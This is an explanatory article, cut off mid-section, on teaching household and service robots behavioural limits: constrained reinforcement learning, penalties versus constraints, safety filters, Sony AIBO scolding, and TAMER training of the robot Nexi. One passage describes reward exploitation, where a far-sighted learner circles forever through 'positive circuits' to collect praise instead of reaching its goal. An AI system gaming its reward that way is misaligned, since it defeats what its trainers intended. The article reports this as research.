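# Teaching household and service robots behavioural limits through human feedback

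## What it means to teach a robot a limit

Household and service robots fetch, clean, carry things and keep people company in homes, hotels and care homes. A behavioural limit is a rule about what a robot must not do, or must keep below a set level, whatever its task. For example, people may want a robot to keep its distance, stay out of the bedroom or never touch the stove. Engineers write such limits into software. Lay users, who have no training in robotics or programming, cannot do that, so researchers have looked for ways to teach limits through things anyone can do, such as scolding the robot, pressing a button, stepping back or stopping the machine. Much of this work builds on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Some of it uses other methods, such as a map on which the owner marks a forbidden area.

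A robot fetching a glass of water might take the short route to the kitchen, through a narrow hallway where its owner's grandmother is standing, and brush past her. It could have taken a longer route through the dining room, which was clear. Explaining why it chose the hallway requires a few terms.

The *state* is the robot's situation at one moment, including its position and speed, where the furniture is, and where the grandmother stands. An *action* is something the robot can do next, such as turning left or slowing down. After each action the situation changes, partly by chance (the grandmother may step aside or step backwards), and the learning program receives a *reward*, a number the designer assigns to what has just happened. Reaching the kitchen might bring 10 points. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state. It can specify one action or give each action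 a probability. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9 per step, 10 points four steps away count for about 6.6 now, which favours quick routes.

Learning is then a search for the policy π with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. In the notation of Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, that total is

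J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the next, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might do. The grandmother does not appear in this formula. If the designer rewarded only a quick arrival, brushing past her was the right answer to the problem as posed, and more training would only have made the robot better at it.

One remedy is to keep a second account. A *cost function* scores how unsafe or unwanted an action is in a given situation, for instance 1 for bumping into a person and 0 for everything else. Summing the costs in the same way as the rewards gives an expected total cost, J_c(π), and the problem becomes

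maximise J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where d is a threshold that somebody chooses in advance. This is a constrained Markov decision process ("Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action). A household with several limits gets several cost functions, each with its own threshold. Kushwaha and colleagues trace the framework to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman and call it the prevalent one in research on safe reinforcement learning.

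### Penalty or constraint

Subtracting points for each collision, instead of keeping a second account, may not stop the robot from taking a risky route. Suppose the short route to the kitchen, through the hallway, earns 10 points and carries a 1% chance of a collision, while the long route earns 8 and carries none. If each collision subtracts P points, the short route is worth 10 − 0.01 × P on average, so the two routes are equal at P = 200. A penalty of 100 points looks severe next to a reward of 10, but it leaves the short route at 9 points, more than the long route's 8, and the robot keeps using the hallway.

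The figure of 200 also holds only for these rewards. If the designer decides that speed matters more and makes the short route worth 50 points, the penalty has to exceed 4,200 before the robot changes its route. By contrast, a constraint that the collision risk on any trip may not exceed 0.1% rules out the short route, which has a 1% risk, however many points it earns.

The words "on any trip" matter because the standard formula limits only an average. A robot that takes the short route on one trip in ten, chosen at random, has an overall collision risk of exactly 0.1%. It also earns an average of 8.2 points a trip instead of 8, so this mixture is the best policy that the averaged constraint allows. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies in constrained problems can be random in this way, mixing actions to meet the threshold exactly. But the grandmother still faces the full 1%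 risk on about one trip in ten.

Discounting can also weaken a limit, because the standard formula shrinks future costs just as it shrinks future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a 1% chance of a collision 22 steps ahead counts as slightly less than 0.1%, so the short route would pass the test only because the hallway is far away. A designer who wants to limit the actual probability of a collision has to leave the costs of a trip undiscounted.

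Penalties and constraints are nevertheless closely related. A common way to solve the constrained problem is to have the robot maximise reward minus a penalty of λ for each unit of cost, and to adjust λ as the robot learns. The algorithm raises λ while the measured cost is above the threshold and lowers it while the cost is below. In the example with the averaged limit, λ settles at 200 points per collision, and if the short route later earns 50 points, the algorithm moves λ to 4,200 without human intervention. In practice, a constraint lets a person state the acceptable level of harm instead of guessing the right penalty, which the algorithm works out.

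*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) shows how much a badly guessed penalty weight can matter. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned rewards for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay within a safe region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot collected its reward but committed massive safety violations. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own method, which recalculates the weight at every update to respect the limit, kept violations close to the allowed threshold. These tests were simulated and involved only one limit at a time, so they are evidence of how sensitive penalties are to the chosen weight, but little evidence of how robots would behave in homes.

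According to *Safe Value Functions* (2021), a large enough penalty can also secure safe behaviour, with the required size depending on the discounting, the rewards and the physics of the system. But an enormous penalty can lead to poor exploration, so the smallest sufficient one is preferable. Similarly, according to *CSPO* (2026), penalty methods often need large or problem-specific weights, which can make the resulting behaviour overly conservative. A robotics engineer can retrain the robot with a different weight, but a lay user who scolds it has no idea what weight the scolding carries. This seems to be the better argument for constraints in a home. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) argues more generally that constraints are the more natural way to state safety requirements.

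Even with a constraint, a robot can break the limit while it is learning. The penalty-adjusting method that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison usually respected the limit by the end of training but broke it along the way. In the circle task, violations jumped when the robot learned to run, before the penalty had risen enough to prevent them. These violations affect nobody in a simulator, but they can affect real people when a robot learns in a home.

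### Limits that are hard to write down

The example so far has assumed that somebody can write the cost function. This is easy for some limits. A maximum speed is one number, and the robot measures its own speed many times a second, so a line of code can cap it. A forbidden room is nearly as simple if the robot has a map. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that the safety signal is straightforward to define in cases such as a robot breaking its own arm.

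A limit such as "Do not crowd my grandmother" is harder to specify because no sensor measures crowding. Half a metre may be fine when the robot hands her a cup but far too close when it approaches her chair from behind. She may mind closeness more in the evening or when she has her walking frame, and her grandson may not mind it at all. An engineer could write a rule for each of these circumstances but has never met her, and the family members who know what bothers her cannot write the rules themselves.

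Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) use a household robot as one of two running examples in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Even after general training, the robot has to learn where its new owners keep things and which behaviours they want it to avoid. They write that for many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem itself, and that a true one may not exist where tastes are subjective or inconsistent. Instead, the family reacts to what the robot does, and a learning program estimates a reward function from this feedback.

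Metz and colleagues report that feedback is commonly divided into explicit signals, which a person gives on purpose, and implicit ones, such as facial expressions, which a person gives without meaning to teach. A third label, "multi-modal", covers combinations. They find the scheme rather broad, but it is enough to sort the main channels of feedback.

| What the person does | Kind of feedback | What the robot can take from it |
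|---|---|---|
| Praises or scolds | Explicit | The last behaviour was welcome or unwelcome |
| Presses a button | Explicit | The same, at a clearly marked moment |
| Steps back or frowns | Implicit | Something about the distance, speed or direction was uncomfortable |
| Stops the robot | Explicit | The robot seemed about to do harm |
| Steers for a moment, then lets go | Explicit | This path was wrong, and another was better |
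| Shows a picture, marks a map or speaks a rule | Explicit | A place, an object or an action is off limits from now on |

These signals differ in how much the robot must work out for itself. Scolding is evaluative feedback, meaning approval or disapproval of what the robot has just done, and it does not specify what was wrong. The grandmother may have objected to the distance, the speed, the noise or the spilled water. A spoken rule specifies the offence and can be given beforehand, but the robot has to connect a word like "crowd" with something its cameras can measure.

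People also make mistakes as teachers. Someone who scolds the robot two seconds late, for example, may be scolding the wrong action. Gu and colleagues point out that existing methods often neglect that people may give the wrong safety signal, or that several people in one home may hold different values.

The kind of limit a robot learns also depends on how it uses the feedback. In the scheme that Metz and colleagues formalise, feedback trains an estimate of the reward, and the robot then maximises that estimate. A limit taught this way is a penalty, so enough reward elsewhere can outweigh it, as with the 100-point collision. The same scolding could instead train a cost function with its own threshold, or mark certain states as forbidden. The person in the hallway scolds the robot in the same way in each case, and cannot tell from the outside which kind of limit it has learned.

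### Learning about harm without causing it

Learning by trial and error creates a safety problem known as the exploration problem. According to Gu and colleagues, a robot that learns only from experience, without a model of what its actions lead to, cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. They compare it to infants, who explore with their mouths and sometimes put harmful things in them.

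If each trip down the hallway carries an independent 1% risk of collision, a robot that learns only from collisions needs a hundred trips on average to get its first lesson. There is a 37% chance that a hundred trips pass without a collision, in which case the robot wrongly learns that the hallway is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that a route meets the 0.1% limit on collision risk takes about 3,000 trips without a collision, or ten months at ten trips a day.

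Human feedback shortens this considerably, because people object to near misses. The grandmother flinches on many trips when nothing touches her, and a collision counter would miss what the robot can learn from each flinch. But the robot still has to come close enough to make her flinch. Any method that relies on reactions to what the robot has already done can reduce the harm involved in learning a limit, but can't eliminate it.

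Several methods can further reduce the risk of harm while a robot learns. The robot can start from a cautious policy prepared by someone else, although Gu and colleagues warn that the abilities of that first policy may limit what the robot later achieves. It can practise in simulation, where it can't hurt anyone but also doesn't encounter real people. A person can also watch and intervene, for instance through stop-feedback, which means halting the robot when it seems about to do harm. Gu and colleagues consider the human labour this requires prohibitive for complex real-world tasks, and suggest that the robot should also ask questions and explain its behaviour. In their simulations, Achiam and colleagues added the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost function, so that the cost began to rise before the robot reached the boundary.

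Averages and gradual learning are weak protection for limits that must hold at every moment. Kushwaha and colleagues list torque limits on robot arms and minimum distances between vehicles as examples, and report that engineers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learning program. One such mechanism, a *safety filter*, checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a forbidden state.

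The filter has to look ahead, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a later violation unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from the grandmother. It drives at one metre per second and its brakes slow it by one metre per second each second, so it needs half a metre to stop. At 90 centimetres from her it hasn't yet broken the rule, but even if it brakes immediately, it will stop only 40 centimetres away. The filter therefore has to start braking at one metre, and earlier if she may be walking towards the robot.

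Gu and colleagues distinguish three ways to intervene. Action masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. Action replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as standing still. Action projection looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed, perhaps the same path at half the speed. All three filters protect the person even while the policy is still bad, which makes them attractive for a robot that learns at home. But a filter requires a prediction of what each action will do and a definition of the forbidden states. Simple geometry can define a distance of half a metre, but crowding still lacks a definition, and some recent filters try to learn the forbidden states from camera images.

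### Home robots in late 2026

The robots on sale can get into such situations, though rarely entirely on their own. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025), in *NEO Home Robot*, announced 1X's humanoid NEO at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. According to the company, it opens doors for guests, fetches items and turns off the lights from the first day. For a chore it does not know, the owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely, which also teaches the robot. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X promises early owners "basic autonomy". In July 2026, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, praised the robot's hands but wrote that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

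Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up that began sending humanoids into homes in late July 2026, takes remote steering further. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a pilot open to 1,000 households, in which robots that cost $50,000 each to make vacuum, clean kitchen counters and take out the trash for $30 an hour. In October, Frandino's Reuters report *Can a humanoid robot clean your house* described the bet behind such a service, that humanoids may cope with cluttered, unpredictable homes where earlier automation struggled. For now, they do so partly with human help. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told the local broadcaster KTVU in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. In December, Maxam (2026) still reported in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots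 for regular home cleaning* that a person was controlling every robot remotely.

Other makers are in a similar position or further behind. Weave Robotics offers Isaac 0, a stationary machine that folds laundry at home, but New Atlas reports that a person steps in remotely to make sure the last stage of the fold is neat. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus humanoid to customers in late 2027, and that the obstacles are the hands, durability and AI.

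Most of the behavioural limits these robots already have are rules that somebody wrote in advance. NEO is not allowed to pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and The Robot Report mentions "no go" zones in the home that the robot will never enter. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that Tau's robots avoid ladders and anything that involves medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay at home for the whole visit. A rule about the grandmother is harder to put into a service policy than a rule about ladders. Remote steering does not solve this, because the operator has never met her either and sees the hallway only through the robot's cameras.

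## Sony's robot dogs: praise and scolding as a way to set limits

Sony's AIBO, an entertainment robot that resembles a small dog, has let owners do some of the teaching for decades. It switches between built-in behaviours such as walking, sitting and kicking a ball. Sony's *Operating Instructions* (2001) covered the ERS-311 and ERS-312 models. According to a page of Sony's ERS-312 manual, *Learning, Teaching what is good and what is bad (breeding)*, repeated praise makes the robot tend to carry out its current behaviour more often, and repeated scolding less often. Sony also warned there that owners could teach some things only at certain stages of the robot's development, or only to robots of a certain character.

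Owners could scold an ERS-312 by gently pressing its head so that it faced upwards, pushing the tail switch quickly or saying "Don't do that". According to Sony, the robot "will do less of its current behavior" in response. Holding the tail switch for three seconds or more could instead change its operating mode. On the ERS-210N, owners used the head sensor for both praise and scolding. Sony's *Communicating for training aibo* describes praise as moving the fingers back and forth twice under gentle pressure, and scolding as one firm, brief press. The later ERS-7 had sensors on its back. Sony's *Talking to the aibo robot* describes light strokes there as praise and very light taps as scolding.

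The current aibo, the ERS-1000, keeps this scheme. Sony's *Touching aibo* lists petting on the head, on the back or under the chin as a compliment and a tap on the back as a scolding. Sony's *Help Guide* also lists set phrases that get a sad reaction, including "Bad boy", "I don't like it" and "That's not right". The reaction shows the owner that aibo registered the scolding, but not that it will behave differently later.

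Sony says much less about how the robot learns. The *Help Guide* advises owners to "teach it a lesson" when the robot gets into mischief, but doesn't explain how many scoldings a lesson takes, how long it lasts or whether it carries over to another room. Sony's *Using the head sensor of AIBO* comes closest to promising a limit, but says only that the robot "tends" not to do things its owner has scolded it for. Sony's *Getting to know aibo* compares the current model to a puppy that may not behave as told.

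The instructions for tricks are far more exact. The owner says "Learn this" and moves the robot's front paws while pressing the paw pads, recording up to 15 seconds of movement. The robot can store up to 30 of these tricks, which the owner can view in an app. The *Help Guide* has no comparable page for prohibitions, so the owner can't check which limits the robot has stored. Resetting the robot erases everything it has learned.

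### How a scolding could change behaviour

The Sony patent *Machine apparatus and its driving method, and recorded medium* (Takagi and Omote, 2005) describes one way a robot could change its behaviour in response to scolding, though it doesn't prove that any AIBO on sale worked like this. The patent represents the robot's behaviours as points in a network, and each link carries the probability that the robot will go from one behaviour to the next. The program compares the owner's voice with stored words of praise and scolding, and reads gentle, sustained pressure as a stroke and brief, hard pressure as a slap. Praise raises the probability of the link the robot has just followed, for example by 10%, and scolding lowers it by the same rate. The probabilities of the other links from the same starting point shift the opposite way.

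Suppose the robot kicks its ball 20% of the time after walking. If a 10% reduction means multiplying by 0.9, one scolding lowers the probability to 18% and ten lower it to about 7%. Getting below 0.1% takes 51 scoldings, and the probability never reaches zero. Each reduction requires another kick, because the program makes at most one change per transition, however long the owner shouts.

Praise can also cancel the effect of scolding. If a parent scolds the robot for one kick and a child praises it for the next, the probability of kicking ends up at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times its old value. The patent also allows the network to return to its original state over time. That may keep a toy entertaining, but it would make a household robot lose a learned rule without warning.

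In this scheme, feedback changes the policy directly, without estimating future reward, so the scheme is not strictly reinforcement learning. Other work on pet robots did use reinforcement learning. The patent application *Robot device and robot control method* (2004) describes a robot that learns values for its behaviours and uses them to set the probability of selecting each one. In *Teaching robots behavior patterns by using reinforcement learning*, Ullerstam and Mizukawa (2004) had a person teach AIBO behaviour sequences with a remote control.

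In another Sony patent, *Robot device and method for controlling the same*, strokes and pats count, along with commands and play, towards a total that moves the robot from "Baby" to "Child", "Young" and "Adult", each with its own set of behaviours. If such a robot also learned from scolding and stopped kicking after a month of reprimands, its owner could not tell whether it had learned from the reprimands or merely reached the next stage.

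### Clicker training

Praise can only strengthen something the robot already does. AIBO almost never performed some of its many behaviours, such as dances and gymnastic moves, so an owner might wait a very long time for a chance to praise one. *Training of autonomous robots*, a patent on training AIBO with methods borrowed from animal trainers, reports this problem in a simple prototype. The trainer waited for the robot to sit down by chance and then said "sit", which took too long once there were many behaviours to name.

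Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues (2002) turned to clicker training, a technique that professionals use with dogs, dolphins and other animals. A dog trainer first sounds a small metal clicker and then gives a treat, 20 to 50 times, until the dog associates the two. The treat is the *primary reinforcer*, something the animal already wants. The click becomes a *secondary reinforcer*, a signal that has no value of its own but means a treat is coming. Smith and Davis (2008) report proponents' claims that the click marks exactly which behaviour earned the reward and bridges the delay until the treat arrives. In their experiment with dogs, the clicker did not shorten training on a simple task, although the dogs kept up the behaviour for longer once rewards stopped. Faster learning of simple behaviour is therefore doubtful even in dogs, so any benefit for robots would have to come from guiding complicated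 behaviour.

For AIBO, the word "good" served as the click, and "Bravo!" or a pat on the head as the treat. The patent's example teaches the robot to dig on command:

1. The robot sits down. Digging starts from a sitting position, so the trainer says "good", and the robot tries behaviours that are close to sitting.
2. It pushes with both front legs. The trainer stays silent.
3. It raises its left front leg as if to wave hello. Digging uses that leg, so the trainer says "good" again.
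4. It digs. The trainer says "Bravo!" and then the new command word.

The robot has now learned a word but cannot tell which behaviour it refers to, because the trainer approved of three during training. When it next hears the command, it sits, waves and digs in sequence. If the trainer does not say "Bravo!", it tries a shorter sequence, and it keeps shortening it until the trainer approves or only the digging is left.

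Kaplan and colleagues considered the method promising for unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. According to the patent, success depends on whether the robot's map of "close" behaviours matches the trainer's sense of closeness. A trainer who thinks of waving as a greeting rather than a left-leg movement would never have said "good" at the third step.

This technique is poorly suited to teaching prohibitions. "Good" signals that the robot is getting closer to a target behaviour, but a ban on digging has no single target, because any behaviour except digging satisfies it. Silence doesn't help either, since it only signals that the latest attempt brought the robot no closer. A limit also has to hold all day without a command, unlike a trick, which the robot performs on request. The nearest substitute is to teach a harmless alternative, such as lying down on a mat when told to, but this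 helps only if somebody is there to give the command.

Negative words can also direct a robot towards a target action. Sony explained that when an owner taught the ERS-312 an action, "Not even close" made it switch to a different group of actions, "That's wrong" to a different action, and "Almost" to a similar one. In that exercise "That's wrong" meant "try something else now", but an owner who says it about a knocked-over vase probably means "never do this again".

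### Learning how an owner scolds

Sony's approach requires owners to learn the robot's signals. Austermann and Yamada, in *Learning to Understand Expressions of Approval and Disapproval through Game-Based Training Tasks* (2009), instead had AIBO learn how each person naturally expresses approval and disapproval. This is difficult because a robot needs labelled examples to learn from, and it cannot label a remark it doesn't yet understand.

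They solved this with games on a board projected onto a screen. In one, AIBO had to pick the picture that matched a sample. In another, it turned over cards to find pairs, and in a third it played Connect Four against a computer. A game server sent the robot a signal showing whether each move was good or bad, so it could predict the person's reaction. It could deliberately make a bad move, record what the person said and did, and label the recording as disapproval. A fourth task, used for comparison, was ordinary dog training with commands such as "sit down", during which a person secretly controlled the robot.

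Learning then had two stages. In the first, the program grouped similar reactions without knowing their meaning. For speech and tone of voice it used hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how a signal unfolds over time. It sorted touches by duration, with boundaries at half a second and one second. The second stage connected each group with approval or disapproval, using a formula from research on animal conditioning:

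ΔV = αβ(λ − V_all)

In the formula, V is the strength of the link between a cue, such as a word, and approval. ΔV is the change in V after one more example, and α and β set the speed of learning. V_all is the combined strength of all the cues linked to approval that are present. The target λ is 1 if the cue was present when the person approved and 0 if it was absent. With αβ = 0.2, a new word on its own reaches a strength of 0.2 after one example, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three. But if the owner always strokes the robot's head and the stroke already has a strength of 0.9, a new word spoken at the same time gains only 0.02 from the first example. The cue that a particular owner uses most reliably therefore tends to become the strongest.

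The ten participants were all graduate students or employees at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. Of their 2,409 feedback signals, 78.37% were speech, 20.92% were touch and 0.71% were gestures. They gave an average of 3.43 signals per action, usually one touch and several remarks. Many used touch only to show approval, which suggests that a tap on the back is not an obvious way to scold.

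The ten participants each used, on average, 12.3 expressions for approval and 13.4 for disapproval, though one used a single phrase for each and another about 30. Disapproval was more uniform than approval, since eight of the ten most often said *chigau*, "wrong". In Connect Four, where participants often couldn't judge a move, they gave sparse, tentative feedback such as "Is this good?" An owner who is unsure whether the robot did anything wrong may well give similar feedback.

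The program told approval from disapproval with 95.97% accuracy when it combined speech, tone and touch, compared with 83.53% for speech alone, 84.27% for tone and 88.17% for touch. It interpreted about one disapproving reaction in 26 as approval. A method that adjusts probabilities in small steps can recover from such an error, but one that permanently allows or forbids something after a single signal cannot. The accuracy figures come from recordings that the program analysed afterwards, with separate training for each person. The experiment tested only recognition, and AIBO did not learn to refrain from anything.

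In the picture-matching game, the robot used its knowledge of the game to predict participants' reactions, and the experimenters had programmed its choices to improve over time. Yet in the questionnaires, participants gave the statement "The robot understood my feedback" an average rating of 1.27, where 1 was the best. An owner's impression that a scolding has worked is therefore poor evidence that the robot has learned a limit.

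### What was wrong with the kick?

Suppose a robot dog kicks its ball at ten in the evening in a bedroom where a child is sleeping, and a parent says "Don't do that", objecting only to the noise at that hour. A program like Takagi and Omote's can only make the robot less likely to kick after whatever action came before the kick. If the robot had been walking, it will now kick less often after walking, even in the living room at noon. But it will be as likely as before to kick after sitting down, even in the bedroom at night.

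If the parent scolds the robot late, after it has already lain down, it becomes less likely to lie down. Some methods can assign delayed feedback to the right action, but the robot still can't learn from them whether the room or the noise was the problem.

A toy robot that misjudges a limit does fairly little harm. The current aibo weighs about 2.2 kilograms, and a stray kick from it usually just disturbs the family. A 60-kilogram robot moving at the same speed carries about 27 times the kinetic energy. If scolding reduced the chance of it brushing against a grandmother in the hallway from 20% to 2% per pass, and it passed her 50 times a day, it would still brush against her once a day on average.

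Even with a toy, Sony relied on design and safety warnings rather than scolding to prevent injuries. The current aibo has a sensor that measures the distance to obstacles to prevent collisions, and others that detect drops such as the edge of a step. The *Help Guide* also tells owners not to use it within reach of small children, because it could injure someone by falling or colliding. According to Sony's *AIBO Quick Guide* (2004), all the joints of the ERS-7 go loose if something gets jammed in one of them, which protects the owner's fingers without the robot needing any training.

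## The robot Nexi: teaching a distance with two buttons

In the Sony patent, a scolding makes a robot dog less likely to kick after walking, wherever it is. A limit such as "keep your distance" also depends on how close the robot is, because the same step forward is fine at two metres and intrusive at half a metre. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal describe how Nexi, a wheeled humanoid at the MIT Media Lab, learned from button presses to stop about two feet (60 centimetres) from an object, roughly the distance people keep in conversation. They call their study the first to succeed in teaching a robot purely by free-form human reward, meaning that the trainer pressed whenever he saw fit and the robot had no other feedback. In one earlier project the trainer had followed a fixed procedure for rewarding the robot, and in another the robot had also learned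 from demonstrations and programmed rewards.

The trainer held a presentation remote, the kind that speakers use to change slides, and moved the object around the room. Infrared motion-capture cameras tracked the object and the robot. A program used their positions to calculate the state, which consisted only of the object's distance and angle relative to the robot. Nexi had four actions: turn left, turn right, move forward and stay still. A turn lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. A forward step covered about 11 centimetres at the target speed of 7.5 centimetres per second. Nexi had no reverse action, so it could learn to stop short of the object but not to back away when the object came closer.

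### From a button press to an action

The learning method was TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) had tried on simulated tasks in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The first of its three steps is *credit assignment*, working out which behaviour a button press was judging.

One button on the remote meant +1 and another meant −1. A press always comes late, because the trainer has to see the action, judge it and move a thumb. Knox and Stone therefore define the credit of an action as the probability that the trainer was reacting to it. They assume that nobody reacts in less than 0.2 seconds. For Nexi, the program treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds as equally likely.

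Suppose Nexi is moving forward and switches to a left turn, and 0.6 seconds later the trainer presses −1. The press could refer to any moment from 0.8 to 0.2 seconds earlier. Nexi was moving forward for the first 0.2 seconds of that window and turning for the other 0.4. The algorithm divides the −1 in proportion, adding −0.33 to the record for moving forward and −0.67 to the record for turning left. This example leaves out two other settings in the full algorithm. Several quick presses add up, so a trainer can express strong disapproval with a single button.

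Spreading the credit helps with ordinary reaction times but not with longer hesitation. If the trainer presses the button two seconds after a bad step forward has ended, the penalty still goes to whatever Nexi is doing by then. Delay is still a problem for newer methods. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found in simulations that a robot learns less when a person takes over late rather than promptly.

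In the second step, the program predicts what the trainer would think of each possible action. Every credited moment becomes an example consisting of a distance, an angle, an action and a reward. To judge an action in a new situation, the program finds the most similar past examples of that action and averages their rewards, a technique called *k-nearest neighbours*. The number of neighbours, k, is the square root of the number of examples for that action, rounded down. It grows during training, which reduces the influence of any one mistaken press. The program also shrinks the rewards of less similar examples towards zero, so that a few early punishments don't stop the robot from choosing an action in situations unlike those where it was punished.

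For instance, the object might be half a metre straight ahead, and the program might have nine examples of moving forward. It uses the nearest three, which have rewards of −1, −0.67 and +1. The +1 is a mistake, because the trainer's thumb slipped. If these rewards shrink to 95%, 90% and 80% of their values, the predicted reward for moving forward is (−0.95 − 0.60 + 0.80) / 3 = −0.25. If staying still has two close examples with rewards of +1 each, its predicted reward might be about 0.93 after shrinking.

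In the third step, Nexi takes the action with the highest prediction, so here it stays where it is. An action without examples has a prediction of zero, so early in training a single −1 for moving forward is enough to make the robot try something else in that spot. TAMER therefore usually needs no random experiments.

Undeserved praise is harder to correct, because a robot that always picks the best-rated action will repeat a praised mistake until somebody punishes it. In a small simulated grid test by Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), reported in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, TAMER's score never rose above −18 when two thirds of the feedback was positive, but it learned normally from well-judged feedback.

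### A discount factor of zero

With γ = 0, the discounted total is just the reward for the current step. A robot maximises it by picking the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, ignoring anything the action might lead to. This reduces the problem to supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict labels from examples. In this sense TAMER is not full reinforcement learning, although it uses the same vocabulary of states, actions and rewards.

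The reason for this choice is that trainers already consider an action's future consequences when they judge it. Someone who presses −1 as the robot rolls towards a vase is anticipating that the vase will break. If each press already accounts for the action's consequences, adding up future presses would count those consequences again.

Another, practical reason is that people tend to give more praise than punishment, which a far-sighted robot can exploit. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for three steps of a four-step loop and −1 for the fourth. Each lap then earns 2 points. If training ends when the robot reaches its goal, the rewards end too, so a robot with γ = 1 does better by circling forever. Knox and Stone (2013), in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call such loops "positive circuits" and report that 66.7% of the trainers in a simulated maze created at least one. In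 a longer article, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), they put the share at 86.6%.

TAMER learns only which action is right in which situation, so a trainer can't teach it a goal such as "Go to the kitchen without passing my grandmother." Someone would have to stand where the two routes divide and reward the turn into the dining room, then reward the next turn, and so on. If a chair later blocked the dining room, the learned turns would be useless, whereas a robot that had learned the goal could look for another way. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*, compare TAMER's short-sightedness to the way pets and young children choose, and write that the trainer has to micromanage. Knox and Stone got a far-sighted version to work, but in a maze of 30 squares, and only after they changed the task so that it continued after the robot reached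 the goal.

Short-sightedness does little harm when teaching a distance limit, as long as the robot is slow. Nexi could stop almost at once, so the trainer only had to punish the step that brought it too close. With a robot that needs half a metre to brake, the trainer would have to press −1 half a metre before the limit, when nothing looks wrong yet.

Nexi also had no task reward competing with its limit. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER as "reward replacement", because the trainer's predicted approval replaces any task reward. If a designer added points for fast deliveries, enough of them could outweigh the −0.25 for moving closer.

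### Five behaviours

Knox, the first author, taught Nexi five behaviours one at a time. He used the same program and buttons for each, and changed only his presses and how he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front of it | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
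| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still when the object is in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind its back, as if repelled | 7.3 | 16.4 |

The first two rows matter most for behavioural limits. They describe nearly the same movement, and the two-foot gap exists only because the trainer wanted it, not because an engineer programmed it. At 1.5 to 2.5 seconds per action, 9.5 minutes of active training amounts to roughly 230 to 380 actions, all watched by a person holding the remote. That is a reasonable effort for one rule, but it might be too much for a household with a dozen rules.

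Knox taught "go to" first. By the time he taught the other behaviours, he had half a day more practice, a better training strategy and an improved system, so the training times don't show that approaching an object is harder to teach than keeping away from it. The paper's evidence of success is the behaviour in each session and maps of the learned rewards. It doesn't report how often Nexi came closer than two feet after training.

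Learning was fast partly because the state consisted of just two numbers. A home robot starts from camera images, which early versions of TAMER handled poorly. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network and learned the video game *Bowling* from screen pixels, outscoring its human trainers after seven minutes of training. It also used a much wider credit window, covering 0.28 to 4 seconds before the feedback. Longer chores are another obstacle. In *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback* (2023), TAMER completed no tasks on a real robot, while a newer method that builds on ready-made skills succeeded with the same amount of feedback.

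Nexi's distance was also measured from an object, not a person. A year earlier, in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) had tracked the trainer instead. Nexi could reverse in that experiment, and it learned to keep its distance from him along a straight line. The researchers also taught a behaviour closer to a proper limit, staying beyond a minimum distance from a person in any direction, but only in simulation.

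The 2012 work also addressed the problem that a robot has to do something wrong before anyone can punish it. While carrying out one action, Nexi spoke the name of the next, such as "left", and the trainer could approve or disapprove of it with two extra buttons. The program stored the response as if the robot had already carried out the announced action. In principle, the grandmother's family could teach the robot not to drive at her without it ever doing so. They would have to understand where "forward" would lead and press the button in time. The 2012 work did not compare training with and without announcements.

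### Why sessions failed

Nearly all the failed sessions went wrong because the trainer and the program had different information about what was happening. Knox and colleagues describe two main sources of confusion.

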